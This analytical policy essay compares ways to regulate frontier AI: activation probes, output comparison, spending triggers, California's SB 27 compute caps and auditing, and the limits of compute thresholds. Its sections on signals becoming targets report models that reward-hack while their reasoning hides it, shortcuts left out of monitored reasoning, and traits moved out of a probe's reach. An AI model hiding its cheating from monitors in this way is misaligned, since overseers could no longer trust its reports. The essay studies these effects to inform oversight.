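This is more precise than a compute threshold because it could distinguish between two models of the same size. The settings still need to be chosen carefully. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, for reliability. But persistence means continuing despite obstacles, and an operator who tries to stop the system is an obstacle. A safe setting would need a probe that can tell whether the system is persisting despite a broken pump or despite a person trying to stop it, and their definition doesn't separate the two.

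Compliance is hard to check from the reading alone, because the controller adjusts the activations until the reading reaches its target. A reading on target shows only that the controller works, and the agent may behave exactly as before. Boddy and Joseph partly address this by choosing the layers where an adjustment has the largest effect in separate trials, but a regulator would still have to watch what the agent does.

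### Comparing agents by their outputs

Osogami's idea of approving a new agent if it responds much as a trusted one does falls between inspecting a model's insides and restricting its actions. Let P(x) be the probabilities of the new agent's possible outputs when it receives the input x, and Q(x) those of the trusted agent. With a distance *d* between the two and a tolerance ε, the new agent passes if

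d(P(x), Q(x)) ≤ ε for every input x

The test needs no access to the model's weights (its parameters) and works for any architecture. But nobody can check every input, and a good average over a sample doesn't rule out rare disasters.

Suppose the new agent matches the trusted one except on one input in ten million, where it does something completely different (a distance of 1). The average distance is 0.0000001, which would pass any plausible tolerance. If people send the agent 100 million inputs a day, it will behave differently about ten times a day. A tester sampling inputs at random would need about 30 million for a 95% chance of finding one case. The comparison also measures change rather than danger, so a new agent could fail because it refused to help with fraud more often than its predecessor.

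Developers already use something similar in training. A "KL penalty" reduces an agent's reward as its outputs drift away from those of an earlier version. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication study with openly available models, compares training with and without one. Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat on their tasks, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them. This is probably because the reasoning makes up most of the text, so a model can avoid most of the penalty by reasoning as it used to and cheating in a few words at the end. The penalty had some benefit, since models trained without it misbehaved more outside the original tasks. But an inspector who compared outputs on average, or who read the reasoning, could have missed the cheating.

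### When the signal becomes a target

Google found a related effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as changing a test instead of fixing the program it checks. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any product.

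Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

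Together, the figures are worse than any one of them alone. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number grew in proportion to those features, to 1,260. Undisclosed shortcuts would then have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. Even at the end, the model disclosed nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so the reasoning was still useful.

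Cheng adds a reason to be careful with written reasoning in general. Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

The Google run penalised text, not activations, so it is only indirect evidence about probes. Boddy and Joseph expect probes to withstand deception better, because an agent that controls its outputs may not control its activations. That seems right if nobody trains the model against the probe. But training a model to lower its reading can remove the trait or move it somewhere the probe doesn't measure, and the reading is the same either way.

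A developer could make the signal less reliable even without training on it. Suppose it builds 20 versions of an agent and submits the one with the lowest reading. If the readings vary as much from measurement error as from real differences, then on average half of the submitted version's apparent advantage over the average version is error.

Google responds by not penalising anything a model writes in its reasoning, and a law could similarly forbid training against a probe. A regulator could also keep its own probe, built from scenarios that developers haven't seen. But a legal ceiling or an insurance premium tied to a probe's reading gives developers more reason to find ways around such rules, because they benefit from a low reading. Internal signals are therefore safer to use as triggers for closer investigation than as a pass mark.

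### Access to weights and training records

Each version of the position requires a different kind of access. To enforce a ban on long-term planners, inspectors need the training code, the reward and the length of the training tasks. To compare outputs, they only need to query both agents, but many millions of times. Probes require the most access, because someone needs the weights to run the model and record its activations. The European Commission's power to evaluate models might include access to the weights. California's SB 53 relies mainly on documents that the company writes.

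Giving a government office a copy of the weights would create another place where they could be stolen. Inspectors could instead examine the model on the developer's computers, but they would need proof that it is the one customers use. They would also have to repeat their inspections, since a developer can retrain a model or switch off its sliders the day after one.

None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A user can delete the line of code that adds αv to the activations, or change the sign of α, so anyone can use a published direction for reducing persistence to increase it instead. A ban on designs has a similar gap. Cohen would exempt pure imitators of people, but he thinks it plausible that someone could retrain one towards another goal and bring out abilities well beyond a human's.

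The remaining option is to decide before release, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Cohen argued in 2024 that developers should not publish the weights of a model that poses a substantial risk of critical harm, and that researchers should study such models in a contained setting, as virologists do with pathogens. But restricting open weights would also limit research that this position relies on. The replication study of cheating and the KL penalty used open models, and much of the research that could show whether probes are reliable needs the same access. A government that restricted open weights would have to give outside researchers another way to examine the most capable models, or leave the evidence about probes to the companies that the probes are supposed to check.

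## The case for regulating the developer

An inspector who needs a company's weights, training code and records is already supervising the company as much as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should openly regulate the company. They want it to cover companies based on features of the companies themselves, and to apply its duties to all their AI development, including work that never leads to a release.

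Proponents of regulating the developer reject use as a trigger for regulation partly because users could rarely detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and would be the victims if the model blackmailed or defrauded them. They object to compute thresholds partly because legislators would have to settle many questions about what to count, and each state might settle them differently. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, since the law would not cover a company that found none.

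### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The wording defines this research as work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. Legislators could change the dollar amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

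Under this wording, a company could spend $2 billion on software that only recognises images and stay outside the law. A company could also argue that its models fall short of "typical human cognition", but the largest developers would struggle to maintain that because they advertise the opposite.

The main argument for the spending test is that companies change more slowly than techniques do. When OpenAI and its competitors turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, a model's training compute became a worse guide to its abilities, but the same few companies still built the best models and spent heavily. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States. They add that legislators without technical training can follow changes in corporate spending more easily than changes in model design.

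This seems right as long as frontier research stays expensive. A company's accounts already record what it spends on research, although a conglomerate would have to separate its general-purpose AI research from the rest. The "plans to spend" clause also covers a new company in its first year, before it has trained anything.

### Risks inside the company

Suppose a company discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute, and a foreign government steals the description. Rules about testing and releasing models would not have prevented the theft, because no model left the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or that a company could quietly abolish the internal body meant to guard against such threats.

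Other risks come from combining models. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own safety test, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A system of several hundred small models working in parallel raises a similar problem, since each may be far below a compute threshold.

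A company can also use a model internally without ever releasing it, for example to trade on financial markets or to build the next model. If that model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, it could pass the flaw on to its successors or weaken the monitoring of other systems. The intrusions of summer 2026, which came from OpenAI models in research and testing, make the general concern about internal use much less hypothetical than when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote.

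But a law with a compute trigger can cover internal use too. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The definition requires an incident involving a frontier model, so it would not cover the stolen training method until someone had used the method to build such a model and the model had contributed to serious harm. Regulating the developer therefore adds the most coverage for trade secrets, staff and governance, and less for the internal use of large models.

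Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that a developer report at regular intervals, rather than for each new model, on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or running. Nobody would then have to decide whether an update makes a model new. The developer would report separately on big decisions between those dates. This suits a model that keeps learning after release much better, though somebody would still have to judge which decisions are big enough to report.

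### Banks and medicines

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. For many financial companies, American law regulates the company rather than each product, with duties that depend on the company's size, because the products change quickly and depend on how well the company is run. A failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, regulators approve each drug separately, and little the manufacturer does can make a batch more dangerous once it has left the factory.

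A model that customers use on the developer's own servers resembles the bank account. The developer can change it at any time, and its safety depends on continuous work against new attacks, such as web pages with hidden instructions that trick an agent into revealing a user's data. Ball and Ramakrishnan even write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". An open-weight model is closer to the medicine, because the developer can't change a copy once someone has downloaded it. The comparison therefore supports supervising the company for most leading American models, but a separate check before open weights are released would still make sense.

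Before the 2008 financial crisis, a lot of risky lending moved to companies outside ordinary bank regulation. If AI rules apply only to the largest developers, some risky research could likewise move to companies just too small for the rules to cover.

### Revenue and spending tests in current bills

Legislators already combine model and company triggers. SB 53, for example, applies its stricter duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a weaker measure of research than spending. A laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money on training and sold nothing would escape SB 53's stricter duties but meet the $1 billion spending test. Spending is easier to disguise than revenue, however, because a company can describe the same engineer's salary as research or as customer support.

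A new California bill moves much closer to the company-based approach. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the computing resources that developers use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026 with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta, and said at the announcement that the technology was "moving too fast".

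### What SB 27 would limit

The bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill targets five companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They want the bill to pass and have advised one of its sponsors, but they openly discuss its weaknesses.

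From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of their compute that these companies could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill does not yet specify the cap. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

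A percentage cap limits how a company divides its compute but not how much it has. Under a 20% cap, for example, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, and a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000. The first company could double its research compute by buying another million chips and renting most of them out or using them to serve customers. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill, reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon has doubts about percentage caps but supports other provisions.

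The second limit is a delay before a company can use a new model to speed up its own research. For a set period after the last change to a frontier model's weights, the company could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve frontier architectures or training methods. "Frontier model" here means any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

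The length of this delay is also blank. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested perhaps nine months. At the rate of progress Faisal reports, a model nine months older than GPT-6 Astra would manage tasks of about seven hours instead of 40. The company's research would still benefit from AI, but the AI would be much less capable.

The clock restarts whenever the weights change, so a model that learns continuously would never become available for research. The company could freeze a copy and wait, but it would then have an older assistant, as the rule intends. The delay therefore suits models that keep learning, which a compute threshold handles awkwardly.

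### The 10^25 exemption

SB 27 brings back one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds, because its limits don't apply to research with models trained on less than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues consider this the bill's most serious flaw. They think algorithms probably improve fast enough that a new model just below the threshold could outperform the older, larger models allowed under a delay of several months. A company could then comply with the delay and lose very little.

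How likely this is depends on how much compute was used to train the older model. If training took 2 × 10^25 operations, the new model needs algorithms only about twice as efficient. If it took 10^26, the new model needs a tenfold gain within the delay, though some of that gain could come from learning from a larger model's answers.

The same exemption affects which companies are covered. As Lifland and colleagues read the bill, the $1 billion must be research spending on models above 10^25. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year but does $2.2 billion of the work with smaller models. Only $800 million would count, and the company would escape both limits. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. This would make the bill more like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which is based on a company's total spending on general-purpose AI research, regardless of model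 size.

Timing is the other main worry. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and one of them gives May as his median date. Even a limit that began on 1 April, which would be very quick for legislation, could come too late. Federal law may also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

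The maximum penalty for each day of each violation is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a single violation that lasted all year would cost $365 million. A company with a $20 billion research budget might treat that as a fee of less than 2% of its budget, so the missing percentage matters a great deal.

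### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Enforcing a cap on research compute requires knowing what each chip was doing. SB 27 would require monthly reports on how companies divide their compute, but Lifland and colleagues say that independent verification would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit, and would depend on figures from companies with a strong reason to understate their research compute.

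Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also published by the AI Futures Project, propose a way to do the audit. In their example, a company devotes about 66% of its compute to improving capabilities and 19% to serving customers. A slower version of the same company devotes 20% to capabilities and 51% to customers, and also devotes more to safety research and checking for misuse. The figures are illustrative and were not measured at any real company.

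On the project's website, which has the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time, the hours used and the model or data involved. If an AI agent starts a job, the log records which agent.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute sat idle.
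3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest step. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they have no crisp definition. As a check, the company would publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects it had labelled as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute under that label were capabilities research, the chance of including at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

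In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested instead that companies spend at least 25% of their compute on work whose code and outputs they publish, with limited exceptions. An auditor would check that the work was published and wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company would have little reason to include its best methods in this work, because competitors could read them. The exceptions would need care, since some safety research, such as finding ways around a model's safeguards, is risky to publish.

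A company can also understate the share of its compute that goes to research when it converts different chip types into one unit. Suppose it has equal numbers of two types of chip that do the same amount of useful work, but one type has twice the advertised speed of the other. If the company does all its research on the chips advertised as slower, research takes half of its real capacity but only a third of its advertised operations. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, so the company could report the lower figure. A fixed conversion table for all companies would remove most of this freedom.

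Dean and Larsen conclude that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. With additional measures, they think an audit could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, or 40% more than it reported. Such an audit would be too imprecise to catch small breaches, but it would easily distinguish a company at 15% from one at 66%.

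The effect of a cap is harder to estimate. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the point when AI-driven research sharply accelerates progress, but they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. A company that cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute would return to its original amount of research compute once its total compute had grown 4.4 times, so the cap would probably have to be lowered over time.

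### Small developers

A spending trigger misses companies that build dangerous models cheaply. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, a company could complete eight in a year and spend about $100 million on staff without reaching $1 billion. SB 53 would cover that company from the start of its first run, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would not. A firm that modifies someone else's open-weight model could spend far less.

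Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for large companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. If the risky models came from a manageable number of smaller firms, a second set of company rules might cover them. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models. Such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

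They reply that the most advanced developers will still create risks of their own, so society will need rules for companies whatever happens elsewhere. That is a good argument for adding such rules, but it doesn't justify dropping the compute threshold. A law could cover any developer that crosses either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. SB 27's main limits require both, which keeps the number of companies covered small but misses any that cross only one.

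### Affiliates and contractors

A company could also try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. They can disregard a subsidiary's separate legal identity, treat related firms as one employer, or ask whether the same owner controls two banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these methods to work especially well in AI, because so few companies operate at the frontier that a sudden reorganisation would be obvious. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's total.

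Tests of common control don't cover independent companies. Under SB 27, a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no delay, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer. A rule could count research that a developer commissions or pays for, but a startup that sells a better training method to anyone would be much harder to cover. The broader the rule, the more it would burden the small companies that a spending threshold is meant to exempt.

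### Costs to large companies

A company-wide rule can burden a large developer even when its work is harmless. As with a compute threshold, the size of the burden depends mainly on what the rule requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe requirements ranging from public disclosure to licences, security clearances and constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or consult outside auditors before its riskiest decisions. Disclosure would add very little to the cost of a $1 billion research programme whose models were all safe.

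A cap on research compute would restrict work on a cheaper translation model or a better medical assistant as much as work on an agent that designs its own successor, unless the model was small enough to be exempt. Supporters of SB 27 can reply that general improvements are hard to confine to harmless uses, and that a company under the cap could still sell its existing models. Even so, the cap is justified only if faster AI progress in general is dangerous. Someone who worries mainly about particular abilities, such as hacking, would have reason to prefer a narrower rule.

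A spending test could also discourage safety work. If safety researchers' salaries count towards the $1 billion, a company just above the line could escape the law by dismissing some of them. Legislators could exclude safety spending from the total, but companies would then have a reason to relabel other research as safety. An auditor would have to classify employees' work as well as the computing jobs run on the company's chips.

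## Does training compute still track what a model can do?

SB 27 picks out companies mainly by their spending, but it uses a compute threshold to decide which models its limits cover. SB 53 and the European AI Act rely on compute thresholds too. Such thresholds make sense only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. A threshold can work as a first filter despite some exceptions, but it fails if many models below it are as capable as those above it.

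### Scaling laws and an early critique

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported a "scaling law" for language models, in which the error in predicting text fell smoothly as training compute grew. The error was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, so ten times the compute multiplied the error by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11%.

Even seemingly small reductions in error came fairly reliably with better performance on practical tasks, according to Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Companies could forecast what a larger training run would bring before they paid for it, and regulators could expect the next big advance to come from one of the few companies able to afford such a run. Pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text) also took 90 to 99% of all training compute when the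 European Union drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind.

Even in 2022, a model's abilities depended partly on how its developer used the compute. That year DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about 5.0 × 10^23 operations.

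The best-known early critique is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments had set would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed to newer, smaller models that outperform older, larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which came out about seven months earlier and took about five times as much compute to train.

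Hooker's example compares models released at different times, and a regulator could allow for that by lowering its threshold often enough. She herself recommended thresholds that change over time, along with a broader index of risk. In 2024, compute was still a fairly good guide to which of that year's models were most capable.

### Large gains from a little extra training

Reasoning models were a bigger problem for training compute as a measure of capability, because they improved a great deal with little extra training. OpenAI's small o1-mini was an early example. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH test.

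Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Adding that much to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would bring it to at most 9.9 × 10^25, still below the American threshold. Part of the gain came from inference compute, which is not counted as training compute.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with about a fifth as much compute as it used to pretrain the base model, and the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. Anthropic's data show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than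 o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

These are mostly scores on mathematics, science and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. They are weaker evidence about abilities such as persuasion. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a broader index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Epoch AI connects this with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing fits only roughly, since OpenAI didn't release o1 until that September.

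Reasoning training may not keep improving models with so little compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the former OpenAI research chief Bob McGrew, who expects reasoning to reach "log-linear returns", where each further improvement requires multiplying the compute, as in pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that uses a tenth of pretraining's compute would match it within five months. California's threshold counts reinforcement learning, so the official total would rise too, and compute might again become a better guide to what a model can do.

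Adding pretraining and reasoning compute together gives a total that is hard to interpret, because an operation used for reasoning training may raise ability much more than one used for pretraining. Nobody knows the right conversion rate, which probably depends on how good the base model is. If only pretraining methods were improving, Epoch AI notes, governments could lower their thresholds from time to time. Distillation makes the total still harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

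### Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to rely on estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed some information about its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. Kaplan, one of the physicists behind the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress.

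McCandlish, his co-author in 2020 and now also at Anthropic, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss very capable models and had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

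This is the most direct evidence so far that capable models can fall below the American threshold, because it comes from a company that has the records. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but McCandlish says that publishing the information hurts the company competitively, and he uses it to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

The disclosures don't name the models or give a figure for any of them. The first post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He guesses that the models below 10^26 include several versions of Opus, the next size down.

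If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic would count as a frontier developer in California because of them. But SB 53's duties for each frontier model, such as the report before release, would not apply to the Opus models below the threshold, even if one of them was among the most capable models in the world at the time.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's total includes generating synthetic data or training any larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one. The number format could affect the total too, because many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The same chips running for the same time might perform 8 × 10^25 operations in the 16-bit format and 1.6 × 10^26 in the 8-bit format. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's figures, does not adjust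 for this difference. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations in the 8-bit format for an earlier Opus model, and now thinks part of his error was assuming that format.

The highest estimate in those data is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence fits Kaplan's account, but it is weak evidence because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

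### An ability that needs 10^26 operations today

How long a threshold lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that never took the same tests. They estimate that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. The compute needed for a fixed ability after t years is then

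C(t) = C(0) ÷ 6^t

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years). An older estimate, that efficiency doubles every nine months, gives about 30 months.

About 37 months ago, President Biden signed the order that introduced the 10^26 threshold. If the sixfold rate held throughout, an ability that would have needed 10^26 operations then would need about 4 × 10^23 now. At the slower rate, it would need about 6 × 10^24. The estimates differ by a factor of almost 15, but both are below the European threshold as well as the American one.

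Compute matters a great deal, but efficiency gains also make it a poor fixed threshold. Our World in Data reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to about 26 times more compute each year, with algorithms responsible for roughly 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80% for that share. At any one time, the model with 100 times more compute will usually be the better one. But a model trained with 10^25 operations two years from now would be equivalent to one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 today, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover only the older model.

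The sixfold figure is an average and may not apply at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient.

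Suppose a year of new methods has the same effect as multiplying training compute by six at 10^26 operations, but only by three at 10^25. After a year, a developer using 10^25 operations would get the equivalent of 3 × 10^25 and need about another year of progress to match the older, larger model. A small company may also not know the best methods, since the leading developers keep many of them secret. So 15 months is probably too short for a typical startup, though it may be about right for a leading developer that wants to build a smaller model.

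Nesov makes a similar point about the most dangerous abilities. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and this year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it still takes 10^26 operations. Whether a threshold of 10^26 is too high therefore depends on which ability a government is worried about and when that ability first appeared.

### Too many models above the line

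A fixed threshold also makes the opposite mistake. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, it covers a growing number of models that are nowhere near the frontier. The projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The range is wide:

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
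|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that were state of the art, widely used or otherwise notable, and it counts a base model and its later variants once. A law that treated each variant as a new model would cover more. However, Anthropic's disclosures suggest that outsiders overestimated the compute behind its models. If they also overestimated it for other companies' models, fewer have crossed 10^26 than the trend implies. Half of the notable models have no compute figure, so nobody outside the companies can tell how accurate the projection for 2027 was.

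If the largest training run kept growing 4.3-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations, it would reach about 10^29 at the start of 2030. A model just over the threshold would then have used about a thousandth as much compute.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 103 to 306 models to exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. They also consider a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The number of newly covered models would then stay fairly stable, at around 15 a year, but capable models trained efficiently would fall below the threshold more easily. With Astra as the reference, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25, and it would rise with every larger run while efficient developers needed less and less compute.

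### The proposal to lower the American line to 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53, treating its threshold of 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026, according to IT之家, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a federal bill Anthropic wrote and circulated in Congress in October also classifies models above 10^25 as frontier systems.

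David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected at once. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The cost of complying would burden small firms and independent developers more than rich laboratories, which could gain an advantage.

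The worry about startups has some basis. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, one of 10^25 costs about $11 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Many more firms adapt open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B took almost 4 × 10^25 operations, so if the federal rule counted the original training, as California's does, it might cover a startup that had only spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Llama. That fine-tuning would still leave the total below 10^26.

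Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is less convincing, because it relies on training compute to identify frontier models. That figure is about right for GPT-6 Astra. But if some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, they were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold, and some may have been much closer.

McCandlish's statement came four days after Sacks's latest remarks and partly answers them in two ways, though not directly. First, Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers, so a startup could stay outside the rule however much compute it used. Second, McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and would have more models between 10^25 and 10^26. That weakens the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. But Anthropic can't see their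 training data, and a rule that is expensive for Anthropic could still ruin a smaller firm.

Anthropic wants duties that go beyond publishing reports. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes a framework from June in which the company called for government authority to block risky models. A startup that had to wait for such a decision could lose its investors.

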